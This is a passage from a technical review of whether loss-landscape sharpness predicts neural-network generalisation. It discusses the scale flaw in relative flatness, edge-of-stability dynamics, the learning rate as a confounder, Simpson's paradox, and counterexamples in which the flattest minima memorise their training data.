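In ordinary networks the shift is small. When Opazo measured five ResNets on CIFAR-10, B was 10% to 12% above its corrected value at the start. It moved closer to that value as weight decay shrank the average row. Differences of this size could reorder networks with nearly equal B but are unlikely to reverse a strong correlation. Some statistical models fix one class's weights at zero by convention, and Opazo proved that this doubles B on average.

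The flaw matters more when B is part of the training loss. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) tested whether flatness is needed for grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. The experiment rewarded sharp solutions by subtracting a multiple of relative flatness from the loss. Because it used B, training could increase the reward by enlarging the average row without changing the network's predictions.

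Opazo showed that the flaw also alters what networks learn. In each of 45 pairs of networks that initially made the same predictions, a shift in one network's output layer made its B 100 times as large as the other's. After a single training step with B in the loss, the two networks' predictions diverged in every pair, but they stayed almost identical with the corrected version of B. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, networks trained to increase B were on average 10.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, and they recovered after Opazo removed the B term and made a planned change to the optimiser settings. Since B does not depend on the function alone, this loss of accuracy does not show that flatness is necessary for generalisation.

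*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) raises a similar objection to B, which can change substantially with a network's confidence or the scale of its weights while the classifier stays the same. A rise or fall in B during grokking therefore does not show that flatness determines which solution the network reaches.

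## The view that sharpness stands in for training settings

Geodesic sharpness removes more of the ambiguity in the weights than adaptive sharpness does, yet its correlation with the generalisation gap is still negative for the CLIP models and positive for the BERT models. Perhaps sharpness has little influence on error, and the two are correlated only because both depend on the training settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues favour this explanation and point mainly to the learning rate, the number η that multiplies the gradient in each training step. In their experiments, larger learning rates went with flatter networks. If a larger learning rate also lowers error, flatter networks have lower error and τ is positive, but if it raises error, τ is negative.

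Andriushchenko and colleagues add that when a large learning rate improves generalisation, the benefit is closely tied to noise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is noisy because it computes each gradient on a small batch of examples. The amount of noise depends on the learning rate, the batch size, the momentum and, in networks with normalisation layers, the weight decay. A study that varies all of these may therefore be measuring one trend several times. This idea fits the results of Kwon and colleagues, whose τ for adaptive sharpness was much higher when only the batch size or the learning rate varied than when only dropout did.

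### Why a large learning rate limits curvature

Take the single weight w with loss ½aw², where a is the curvature. The gradient is aw, so a step of gradient descent replaces w with w − ηaw. After t steps from a starting value w₀, the weight is

wₜ = (1 − ηa)ᵗ w₀

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a and η means

a < 2/η

If the curvature is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

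With many weights, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if λmax(H) is below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the threshold 2/η is 22.2, and the distance from the minimum along the direction with curvature 20 shrinks by a fifth with each step. At η = 0.11, the threshold is 18.2, and that distance grows by a fifth with each step, so after ten steps it is about six times as large.

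Cohen and colleagues found that λmax tends to keep rising during training as long as it is below the threshold. They call this progressive sharpening. Without it, the threshold alone would not make sharpness follow the learning rate, because every network could end up far below it. According to *Self-Stabilization* (2022), the steps that lower the loss also tend to raise the sharpness for most of training.

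Cohen and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them to compute each gradient. With η = 0.01, λmax rose to the threshold of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, more widely each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss would have grown without limit on an exact quadratic, but in the network it started to fall again, unevenly, while λmax stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and they also found it in convolutional networks and a transformer.

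Two further experiments show how strongly the learning rate controls sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, λmax immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold. They also trained VGG, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a method that approximates infinitely small steps, and its λmax rose from about 6 to a peak of 2,228. The same network can fit its data in 329 steps with η = 0.16, for which the threshold is only 12.5. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that λmax is connected to generalisation.

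### How far the threshold carries over to ordinary training

Most correlation studies train networks on small batches, for which λmax does not settle at a predictable value. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) identifies 2/η as the limit for batch sharpness instead, which is the curvature of one batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. The λmax of the full training loss settles lower, though sometimes only slightly. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), where 2/η was 200, λmax settled at about 200 with batches of 100 examples and at about 208 with the full dataset.

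The sharpness reached in training also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) found a threshold of 38/η for Adam with a common momentum setting, but it applies to a Hessian rescaled by those estimates, and the ordinary λmax usually keeps rising. Even the rescaled threshold does not hold for Muon, a recent optimiser that makes the update to each weight matrix nearly orthogonal. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon trained stably well above the value at which theory predicts oscillation.

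Most training runs also lower the learning rate towards zero, so the threshold 2/η grows and sharpness can rise again before training ends. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) found that rescaled sharpness fell while the learning rate was warming up, stayed at the threshold while the rate was constant, and increased once the rate began to decay.

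The threshold therefore gives a reason to expect flatter networks at larger learning rates, but it cannot predict the adaptive sharpness of a finished network. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness was significantly lower at larger learning rates among their CIFAR-10 ResNets and ViTs. It was also lower among the CLIP models fine-tuned at larger learning rates.

### Opposite effects on error

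When a network is trained from scratch, a larger learning rate often increases both flatness and accuracy. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* reports a series of runs on MNIST with a fixed batch size. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.05 reduced the paper's measure of sharpness from 73,102 to 168 and increased test accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5%.

Raising the learning rate improves accuracy only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, accuracy in the same paper peaked at 80.7% with η = 0.01 and dropped to 60.9% with η = 0.1, while sharpness kept falling. The paper attributes such cases to unstable or poor solutions at very large learning rates. Both experiments report a single random seed, but the 20-point drop is too large to dismiss. A study of these CIFAR-10 networks could find a positive or a negative τ, depending on which learning rates it included.

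Fine-tuning starts from features that the network has already learned, and a large learning rate can damage them. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with a range of settings. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 percentage points but cut accuracy on shifted test sets by 8 points. Two learning rates a factor of ten apart gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

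These results match the correlations for the 72 CLIP models. If a larger learning rate makes the models flatter, helps a little on ImageNet but hurts much more on shifted images, τ should be weakly positive on ImageNet and strongly negative on the OOD sets. Worst-case sharpness without logit normalisation comes close to this pattern.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that much of the damage is reversible. Fine-tuning a larger CLIP model lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 77.7% to 65.4%. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones raised it to 79.9%, and ImageNet accuracy also rose slightly.

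In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied the same damage in four language models with about a billion weights each. They fine-tuned each model on dialogue data at several learning rates and compared the results at equal training loss. The models fine-tuned at larger rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the pretrained models.

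They traced the difference to individual training steps. As a step gets longer, the change in the features grows roughly in proportion, but the drop in loss levels off. For example, if a step of length s moves the features by s and lowers the loss by s − ½s², a step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095 and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. For each unit of loss removed, the features move by about 1.05 with the short step and by 2 with the long one.

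A large learning rate in pretraining seems to have the opposite effect on OOD performance to a large rate in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues found that language models became sharper as the pretraining rate decayed, and that the sharper checkpoints lost more of their general ability in fine-tuning, though they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that larger pretraining rates and shorter decay periods reduced this loss. Sharpness could therefore have a positive τ with OOD error among models that differ in pretraining rate, and a negative τ among models that differ in fine-tuning rate.

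### When the learning rate determines the sign

Even if sharpness and error both depend on the learning rate, the correlation between them need not have the expected sign. Let a be the Pearson correlation of sharpness with the learning rate, b that of the learning rate with error, and c that of sharpness with error. For any three quantities, c must lie in the range

ab ± √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) )

If sharpness and error have no linear connection apart from the learning rate, c equals ab. If they do have another connection, c can be anywhere in the range. Its sign is certain to match that of ab only if the whole range lies on one side of zero, which requires a²b² > (1 − a²)(1 − b²). Multiplying out the right-hand side and cancelling a²b² gives

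a² + b² > 1

For a = −0.8 and b = −0.7, a² and b² add up to 1.13, and c must be between 0.13 and 0.99. For a = −0.6 and b = −0.5, they add up to 0.61, and c can be anything from −0.39 to 0.99.

The condition is simpler for Kendall's τ. The sign of τ between sharpness and error is certain if the other two values of τ (sharpness with learning rate, and learning rate with error) add up to more than 1, ignoring their signs. Suppose these values are −0.6 and −0.5. The sharper network then has the smaller learning rate in 80% of pairs, and the network with the smaller learning rate has the higher error in 75%. At most 20% + 25% = 45% of pairs can break either pattern, so the sharper network has the higher error in at least 55% of pairs, and τ between sharpness and error is at least 0.1.

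Sharpness and error can be positively correlated across a whole collection of networks but negatively correlated among networks with the same learning rate. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) gives an example with three generic variables. If these are learning rate, sharpness and error, the correlation is −0.8 between learning rate and sharpness, −0.7 between learning rate and error, and 0.5 between sharpness and error. Once a regression accounts for the learning rate, the coefficient of sharpness is −0.17, so the sharper of two networks with the same learning rate would tend to have slightly lower error.

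### Simpson's paradox

The learning rate is not the only setting that varies in most collections, and a second setting can hide its effect. Suppose that three networks trained without augmentation and three trained with it have the following values:

| Group | Sharpness | Test error (%) | τ within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 | 1 |
| With augmentation | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 1 |

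The six networks form 15 pairs. The six pairs within the groups are concordant, meaning that the sharper network has the higher error. The other nine pairs compare an augmented network with an unaugmented one, and in these the sharper network has the lower error. For the whole collection, τ = (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) defines as a relationship between two variables that reverses when one divides the population into subpopulations. The example is plausible because, in the VGG-19 networks of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, larger learning rates typically gave flatter minima, but regularised networks were sharper than unregularised ones.

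Other predictors of generalisation show the same paradox. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) tested measures computed only from a model's weights on 200 transformers trained to translate text. When the collection included models trained with unusually large learning rates, one measure's overall trend with translation quality was the reverse of its trend within groups of models. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) found similar reversals among the networks in a competition to predict generalisation.

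### Subgroups of the CIFAR-10 networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for such a pattern by dividing their CIFAR-10 networks into four subgroups, according to whether training used augmentation and whether it used mixup. Within each subgroup of ResNets, they found a strong positive correlation between sharpness and test error. The best measure was adaptive worst-case sharpness with the ℓ∞ norm, normalised logits and a small radius. Across all the ResNets, its τ was only +0.30.

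The overall τ can be so much lower because most pairs compare networks from different subgroups. If 200 networks fall evenly into four subgroups, only about a quarter of the pairs come from the same subgroup. Even with a τ of 1 inside every subgroup, the overall τ could be as low as −0.51. An overall τ near zero is therefore compatible with a strong relationship among ResNets that share their augmentation and mixup settings.

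In the ViTs, larger learning rates again went with lower sharpness, but in most subgroups lower sharpness did not go with lower error. Many ViTs had the same test error even though their sharpness differed by a factor of ten. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that all the runs without augmentation had converged by the end of training, so the learning rate no longer had any visible effect on error. With augmentation, several sharpness measures did correlate positively with error, and the researchers think that fitting the training data more closely still helped these networks.

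If the learning rate does not affect error, it cannot create a correlation between sharpness and error, which explains why sharpness was uninformative among the unaugmented ViTs. But the τ of −0.68 across all the ViTs must come from something other than the learning rate, possibly augmentation or mixup. The explanation can still hold if it includes those settings, but one then also needs to know why they make networks both sharper and more accurate.

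The 56 ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k are more direct evidence that sharpness can reflect a training setting unrelated to error. They formed two clusters when measured by worst-case sharpness with normalised logits, one trained with dropout and stochastic depth and one without, but the clusters did not differ clearly in test error. Within each cluster, networks with stronger weight decay fairly consistently had lower error on three of the OOD test sets, but their sharpness did not reflect this.

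### Correlations that remain when the settings are the same

If training settings fully explained the correlation between sharpness and error, the two would be unrelated among networks trained with identical settings. Jiang and colleagues found a weak association after accounting for up to two hyperparameters, but the other hyperparameters still varied and could have produced it.

Čović and colleagues used each of four optimisers to train a small convolutional network 64 times on CIFAR-10. They used the best hyperparameters they had found for each optimiser, so its 64 runs presumably differ only in their random seed. With a constant learning rate, the Pearson correlation between adaptive sharpness and the generalisation gap across these runs was between 0.45 and 0.69 for every optimiser. Sharpness was less informative when comparing optimisers, as networks trained with one version of Muon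 were less than half as sharp as those trained with SGD, but both had an average generalisation gap of 7 points.

The correlation disappeared when the learning rate decayed during training. One possible reason is that a network trained at a constant learning rate keeps fluctuating, so some runs happen to stop when sharpness is temporarily high and validation accuracy is temporarily low. The SGD networks had reached only 87% training accuracy, which fits this explanation. With a decaying rate, the gaps within each optimiser also varied by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, which left little variation to correlate with sharpness.

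The 50 BERT models are harder to reconcile with the view, because they differ only in their random seed. The strong negative correlation between their average-case sharpness and their error on HANS-L must come from something other than the training settings, such as the shortcuts each model learned.

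## The view that the right sharpness measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the sign of the correlation might depend on the data as well as on training settings. Each sharpness measure reflects some property of the function a network has learned, and whether that property helps generalisation depends on the data. They argue that no sharpness measure can be associated with better generalisation on every data distribution, and they illustrate this with a network small enough to analyse by hand.

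### Sharpness in a diagonal linear network

A diagonal linear network has two weight vectors, u and v, each with one entry per input feature. Its prediction for an input x is the inner product ⟨x, β⟩, where β = u⊙v is the elementwise product of the weight vectors. The prediction is linear in x, but the weights multiply each other, so the loss surface has some of the complications of a deeper network's.

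Let X be the matrix with one training input per row, y the list of labels, and ½‖Xβ − y‖² the loss. In general, the Hessian contains products of first derivatives plus terms multiplied by the prediction errors. At a global minimum with zero loss there are no errors, so only the products remain. A small change in uᵢ changes βᵢ by vᵢ times as much, and a small change in vᵢ changes it by uᵢ times as much. If the data are whitened, meaning that XᵀX is the identity matrix, different features do not interact, and

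H = [ diag(v⊙v)  diag(u⊙v) ; diag(u⊙v)  diag(u⊙u) ]

Each pair (uᵢ, vᵢ) then has its own block

[ vᵢ²  uᵢvᵢ ; uᵢvᵢ  uᵢ² ]

with eigenvalues 0 and uᵢ² + vᵢ². The trace of H is the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ² over all features, and λmax is the largest of these terms.

Both numbers change if one multiplies u by 10 and divides v by 10, although β stays the same. To remove this dependence, one can scale the perturbation of uᵢ by √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and that of vᵢ by the inverse, √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|). The formula printed in the paper appears to swap the two scalings, which would put |vᵢ|³/|uᵢ| in the first entry of each block. With the scalings as given here, the block becomes

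[ |βᵢ|  βᵢ ; βᵢ  |βᵢ| ]

with eigenvalues 0 and 2|βᵢ|. At a small radius, therefore,

S_avg(ρ) ≈ ρ² Σᵢ |βᵢ|  and  S_max(ρ) ≈ ρ² maxᵢ |βᵢ|

Average-case sharpness sums the absolute values of the coefficients |βᵢ|, while worst-case sharpness takes the largest. The usual adaptive scaling, in proportion to each weight's size, replaces |βᵢ| with βᵢ² in both expressions.

### Two networks that fit the same training data

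The table compares a network that relies on one feature with one that spreads its coefficients over four. Its values are sharpness divided by ρ².

| Measure | β = (1, 0, 0, 0) | β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case, scaled as above | 1 | 2 |
| Worst-case, scaled as above | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average-case, usual adaptive scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case, usual adaptive scaling | 1 | 0.25 |

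The first network is flatter by one measure and sharper by two others, and the usual average-case measure cannot separate them.

If the data are whitened exactly, so that XᵀX is the identity, only one β fits the labels, so all the minima compute the same function and can't be ranked by generalisation. But the comparison still holds in an example with fewer training inputs than features. The inputs are (1, 1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1), each with the label 1, and both networks fit all three perfectly. With the first pair of scalings, average-case sharpness is 3ρ² for the one-feature network and 6ρ² for the other, while worst-case sharpness is 3ρ² and 2ρ² respectively.

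On the new input (1, −1, −1, −1), the one-feature network predicts 1 and the other predicts −1. If the true signal is sparse (most of its coefficients are zero), the one-feature network may be right, and low average-case sharpness goes with low error. If all four features matter equally, the other network is right, and low worst-case sharpness goes with low error. The training data are identical in the two situations, so no calculation from the weights and training data alone could rank the two networks correctly in both. The same problem arose with the fine-tuned CLIP models on their different test sets.

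### Two hundred diagonal networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the argument on a sparse regression task with 200 features, 90% of which had a true coefficient of zero. They trained 200 diagonal networks to a training loss of 10⁻⁵, with different learning rates and random starting weights. Half the trace of the rescaled Hessian closely matched the sum of |βᵢ|, as the derivation predicts, and it correlated with test loss better than the ordinary trace did. The best τ was about 0.8, which means the sharper network had the higher test loss in about 90% of pairs.

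The rescaled trace and the rescaled λmax could even rank the networks in opposite orders. So a negative τ for a worst-case measure on a sparse task does not necessarily mean that the measure is faulty. Da Silva and colleagues found such a τ for geodesic sharpness in their diagonal networks.

According to *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), diagonal networks with small starting weights reach solutions with a low sum of |βᵢ|, while those with large starting weights reach solutions with a low sum of βᵢ². The paper also proves that SAM on one example at a time has a better bias for sparse regression than ordinary training or SAM on the full training set. This fits the earlier proof that SAM reduces the trace when it uses single examples and λmax when it uses the full set.

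A low sum of |βᵢ| does not guarantee a low error either. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) describes results for sparse signals and random inputs with independent features. Among all solutions that fit n noisy examples with d features, the one with the smallest sum has an error of order σ²/log(d/n), where σ² is the variance of the noise. Increasing the number of features per example from ten to 1,000 reduces this error by only a factor of three. The paper finds a common pattern in such results, in which the error depends on both a norm of the solution and the covariance of the inputs.

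In the diagonal network, the researchers knew that the signal was sparse and could choose a measure to suit it. Nobody has identified the equivalent of sparsity for ImageNet or MNLI. Without it, the view is compatible with a correlation of any sign, because one can always suppose that a different measure suited the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues themselves consider it extremely challenging to find the right measure for vision transformers on realistic data.

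### When the flattest network memorises

Real networks also have non-linear units, which can make the result depend on small details of the architecture. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks on a simple task. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and compared four designs. Some have biases, which are constants added to a neuron's input before the ReLU. The designs also include a simplified batch normalisation, which divides each neuron's output by its typical size over the training set, and a simplified layer normalisation, which divides all the neurons' outputs for one input by the length of the vector they form.

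| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under a condition on the training set | Yes |
| Biases, no normalisation | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The failure in the third row comes from a network that memorises its training set, using one neuron for each training input xᵢ. In one version of the construction, the neuron's weights are k·xᵢ and its bias is −k(d − 1). The inner product of xᵢ with itself is d, so at xᵢ the neuron receives d·k − k(d − 1) = k. Any other possible input differs from xᵢ in at least one place, so its inner product with xᵢ is at most d − 2. The neuron then receives −k or less, and the ReLU returns zero. With an outgoing weight of yᵢ/k for each neuron, the network gives the right label on every training input and outputs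 zero on every other input. For d = 30 and 100 training inputs, it is right on about one in ten million possible inputs.

This network is nevertheless as flat as any that fits the data. With squared loss and a perfect fit, the trace is twice the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output, taken over the training inputs. If a single neuron fires, with input z and outgoing weight a, that squared length is

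a²(d + 1) + z² ≥ 2√(d + 1)·|az|

The output az is 1 or −1, so the right-hand side is 2√(d + 1). The same lower bound holds when several neurons fire. The memorising network reaches this bound if k = (d + 1)^¼. For d = 30, its trace is then 4√31, or about 22.3.

A network that solves the task completely has the same trace. It needs four neurons, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers, so exactly one fires for any input. Sharpness depends only on the network's behaviour on the training inputs, and for each of these, one neuron fires in each network, with the same strength in both.

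A neuron without a bias cannot fire on only one input, because the plane separating the inputs on which it fires from the rest must pass through the origin. If it fires at all, it fires on at least a quarter of all possible inputs. For networks without biases, Wen and colleagues prove that once the number of training examples n exceeds d by a logarithmic factor, every flattest solution has an expected squared error of roughly d/n or less, up to logarithmic factors.

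They also trained the networks using SAM on one example at a time, with d = 30 and 100 training examples. With biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its performance on new data began to deteriorate after 4,000 passes through the training data. With the simplified layer normalisation, SAM generalised almost perfectly, even though an equally flat memorising solution exists there too. Something other than the trace must therefore influence which flat solution SAM reaches. With the simplified batch normalisation, the four largest neurons had learned almost exactly the four sign combinations of the first two numbers.

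These results contradict the weak hypothesis that the flattest networks generalise well. They also show that the data alone cannot determine the right measure, because the task was the same for all four designs. Similarly, ResNets and ViTs had correlations of opposite sign on the same CIFAR-10 images. The networks in the proofs are far simpler than ResNets or ViTs, but memorising solutions of this kind exist for more than inputs made of 1s and −1s. They exist whenever every training input is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the inputs. The theorem also covers deeper networks with biases in the first layer.

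### A counterexample with a convex loss

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, found a similar failure outside ReLU networks, when the loss on every example is a smooth convex function of the weights, so that every minimum is a global one. Their definition of flatness is also much stricter, requiring the training loss to be exactly zero throughout a ball of radius ρ.

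For n training examples, they let each example be a random string of 2ⁿ bits zᵢ. There is one weight wᵢ per bit and one extra weight w₀, and the loss on an example is

½ max(0, √(Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ² + w₀²) − ρ)²

A weight wᵢ affects the loss only on examples in which its bit is 1. There are so many bits that the chance of at least one being 0 in all the training examples is better than even. Setting that bit's weight to 1 and all others to 0 gives a flat minimum, because no change of length ρ or less raises the training loss. But in new examples, the bit is 1 half the time. If ρ = 0.1, the average loss on new data is about 0.2.

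Setting w₀ = ρ and every other weight to zero gives a sharp minimum with zero loss on all possible examples. Increasing w₀ by δ raises the loss by ½δ², so this minimum lies on the edge of a flat region. The centre of that region, where all weights are zero, is flat and also generalises perfectly. The example therefore shows that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation, but it does not show that sharpness helps.

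Schliserman and colleagues prove similar failures for training methods. When gradient descent minimises the highest loss within a given radius of the parameters, it can converge to a flat minimum that generalises poorly if that radius is slightly larger than the flat region's. SAM can also generalise poorly, and in another example it converges to a sharp minimum even though a flat one exists. Ordinary gradient descent is known to generalise optimally on this class of problems when its step size suits the loss.

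The proofs use particular step sizes and losses designed to make sharpness-aware methods fail. They also require the number of weights to grow exponentially with the number of examples, so 50 examples need more than 10¹⁵ weights. Schliserman and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and that sharpness-aware methods don't always do worse than ordinary ones.

### Inputs on a sphere and inputs on lines

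The memorising network of Wen and colleagues works because a single plane can separate any training input from all the others. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) extend this idea into a general account of how the effect of flatness depends on the inputs. They call data easy to shatter if planes can divide them into many small separate regions.

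*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks with biases and squared loss. It defines stable minima as those where λmax is at most 2/η, the stability threshold of gradient descent. This limit restricts neurons unequally, because a neuron that fires on few examples adds little curvature to the training loss and can therefore have large weights. The restriction on each neuron includes the square of the share of examples on which it fires. This factor is 1,600 times smaller for a neuron that fires on 1% of the data than for one that fires on 40%.

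For any finite set of distinct points on a sphere, a plane can separate any one point from the others. Liang and colleagues prove that for n distinct inputs on the unit sphere with labels between −1 and 1, some network fits every label and has a λmax of at most 1 + 3/n. At a learning rate of 0.4, the limit on λmax is 5, so even a network that has memorised random labels can be well below it. The lists of 1s and −1s that Wen and colleagues used also lie on a sphere.

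Flatness helps much more when the inputs lie in a few low-dimensional regions. If the inputs come from a mixture of m-dimensional balls, the main term in the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as n^(−1/(2m+4)), where n is the number of training examples, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. This is still slow, since halving the term takes 64 times as many examples even for data on lines, where m = 1.

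In an experiment with 50-dimensional inputs, they added noise with a variance of 1 to the labels and trained the same kind of network in the same way on two sets of inputs. They then compared each network's predictions on its training inputs with the noise-free labels. For inputs spread over a sphere, the mean squared error was 1.02, so the network had fitted almost all the noise. For inputs on 20 lines, it was 0.07. Most neurons in the sphere network fired on less than 10% of the data, whereas many in the other network fired on 10% to 40%.

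Real images seem to lie between these cases. When Liang and colleagues trained on 30,000 MNIST digits, with labels from a known function plus noise, the network resisted fitting the noise for tens of thousands of steps. It fitted the noise quickly when they replaced the digits with random Gaussian inputs. The theory cannot predict the sign of τ for ImageNet models, because it covers only full-batch gradient descent on two-layer networks and still lacks a measure of how easy structured data are to shatter.

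### Guarantees for multi-index models

Vardhan and colleagues look for conditions under which the flattest networks do generalise. They study two-layer networks with activations such as the ReLU or the square. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels follow a multi-index model, meaning they depend on the input only through a few fixed directions. They prove that rescaling the layers cannot make every solution that generalises poorly flat. If the first-layer weights point almost at right angles to the directions that determine the labels, the trace stays far above its lowest possible value even after the best rescaling. For ReLU networks trained on n examples, it is about √n times that value, or 100 times for 10,000 examples.

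Their main theorem applies when the labels are a sum of functions that each depend on one direction of the input. A solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum then has a small error on new data, if the labels are almost free of noise and a small network of the same type can reproduce the true function almost exactly. For 500 examples and 5,000 neurons, the standard deviation of the noise must be below roughly 0.0006, when the labels themselves vary by about 1. The error bound can also shrink slowly as examples are added. At one noise level the theorem allows, halving the bound takes 1,000 times as many examples.

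They tested the theory by choosing first-layer weights with a set degree of alignment to the true directions and calculating the output weights that gave the flattest fit. When the labels were a sum of five such functions, the flattest network generalised with every activation they tried. With a single direction, it generalised with the square activation and a leaky ReLU, but not with the ordinary ReLU. It also failed to generalise on a function that two-layer networks cannot approximate well.

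Vardhan and colleagues argue that the two earlier counterexamples do not contradict their theorem, because both rely on inputs with discrete values. The memorising network requires every input to be a corner of the inputs' convex hull, and they say that d Gaussian inputs in d dimensions are unlikely to meet this condition. But d points in general position always meet it. Three points in three-dimensional space, for example, form a triangle, and each of them is a corner. The memorising network therefore exists for Gaussian inputs too if the neurons have biases, a case to which Vardhan and colleagues say their results extend.

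They acknowledge a limitation that may resolve the conflict. Each of their results holds with high probability for a single network, not for all networks at once, so it need not hold for a network whose first-layer weights depend on the training sample. The memorising network has such weights, as does any network that learns its first layer. They also don't provide a training method that reaches the flattest solutions.

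### More data and sharper minima

The amount of training data can change the sign of the correlation in ordinary image classifiers. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared them all using the training loss on the smallest fraction. They moved from each network's weights in 500 random directions until this loss rose above 0.1. They used the distances to estimate the volume of the basin, the region of low loss around the weights. A large volume indicates a flat minimum.

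When loss was measured on 60 MNIST digits, a network trained on only those 60 had a much larger basin than one trained on all 60,000, but its accuracy on new digits was 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the other network. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 also had a larger basin after training on 50 images than after training on 50,000, and its accuracy was 23.0% with the smaller dataset and 75.5% with the larger one. The table shows how the result depends on what makes two image classifiers differ.

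| Difference between the networks | Larger basin | Lower test error | Sign of τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of correctly labelled examples | Fewer examples | More examples | Negative |
| Wrongly labelled examples added | None added | None added | Positive |
| Training method | SAM | SAM, by a small margin | Positive |
| Batch size | Small batches | Small batches | Positive |

Fan and colleagues conclude that most sharp minima generalise poorly but a few generalise better than any flat one. Training on a small dataset almost never finds these few, because their basins are small. Adding data shrinks the basins of the flat solutions that no longer fit, until a formerly sharp solution has the largest basin left. Basins also shrink in absolute terms. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the largest distance in any sampled direction fell to about 28% of its original value as the training set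 grew a thousandfold.

One weakness of the method is that a network trained only on the 60 digits may fit them more confidently and so start further below the threshold, and basin volume does not correct for this. However, Fan and colleagues found the same order for most measures of distance at other thresholds. The pattern was also less regular outside image classification. On modular arithmetic and on a task of separating points along a spiral, networks trained on a moderately large dataset sometimes had smaller basins than those trained on more data, although the differences were comparable to the variation between random seeds.

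The image results fit the comparison between the two collections of ImageNet ViTs, where the collection with more pretraining data had higher worst-case sharpness and lower error. But the amount of data cannot explain the correlations within either collection, because all the networks in a collection had the same training images.

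## The view that sharpness reflects the function being learned

The image classifiers of Fan and colleagues became both sharper and more accurate as the training set grew. This may be because more examples require a more precise function, and this precision makes a network sharp. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Israel Mason-Williams and colleagues make a similar argument about training in general. They propose that a solution's sharpness reflects the complexity of the function the network has learned, by which they mainly mean how tight and irregular its decision boundaries are. A network needs such boundaries to memorise random labels, and may also need them to tell similar classes apart. Sharper networks could therefore have higher error in the first case and lower error in the second.

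This changes the conclusion of the compression argument, because the task may require the extra bits it takes to describe a sharp minimum.

### How a tight boundary makes a network sharp

A classifier with one weight and one bias shows the mechanism. Its output is wx + b, and the boundary lies where the output is zero. If the two classes have examples at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, setting w = 8 and b = −8 puts the boundary at x = 1 and gives outputs of −4 and 4. If the examples move to 0.9 and 1.1, the same outputs require w = 40 and b = −40.

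Both classifiers are equally confident and make no errors. Changing b by 5% moves the boundary to 1.05 in both cases. This shift covers a tenth of the distance to the nearest example for the first classifier and half the distance for the second. The trace of the rescaled Hessian, which determines average-case adaptive sharpness at a small radius, is 2.5 for the first classifier and 57 for the second. Relative flatness, for which higher values also mean sharper, rises by the same factor of 22.

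### The Fisher–Rao norm

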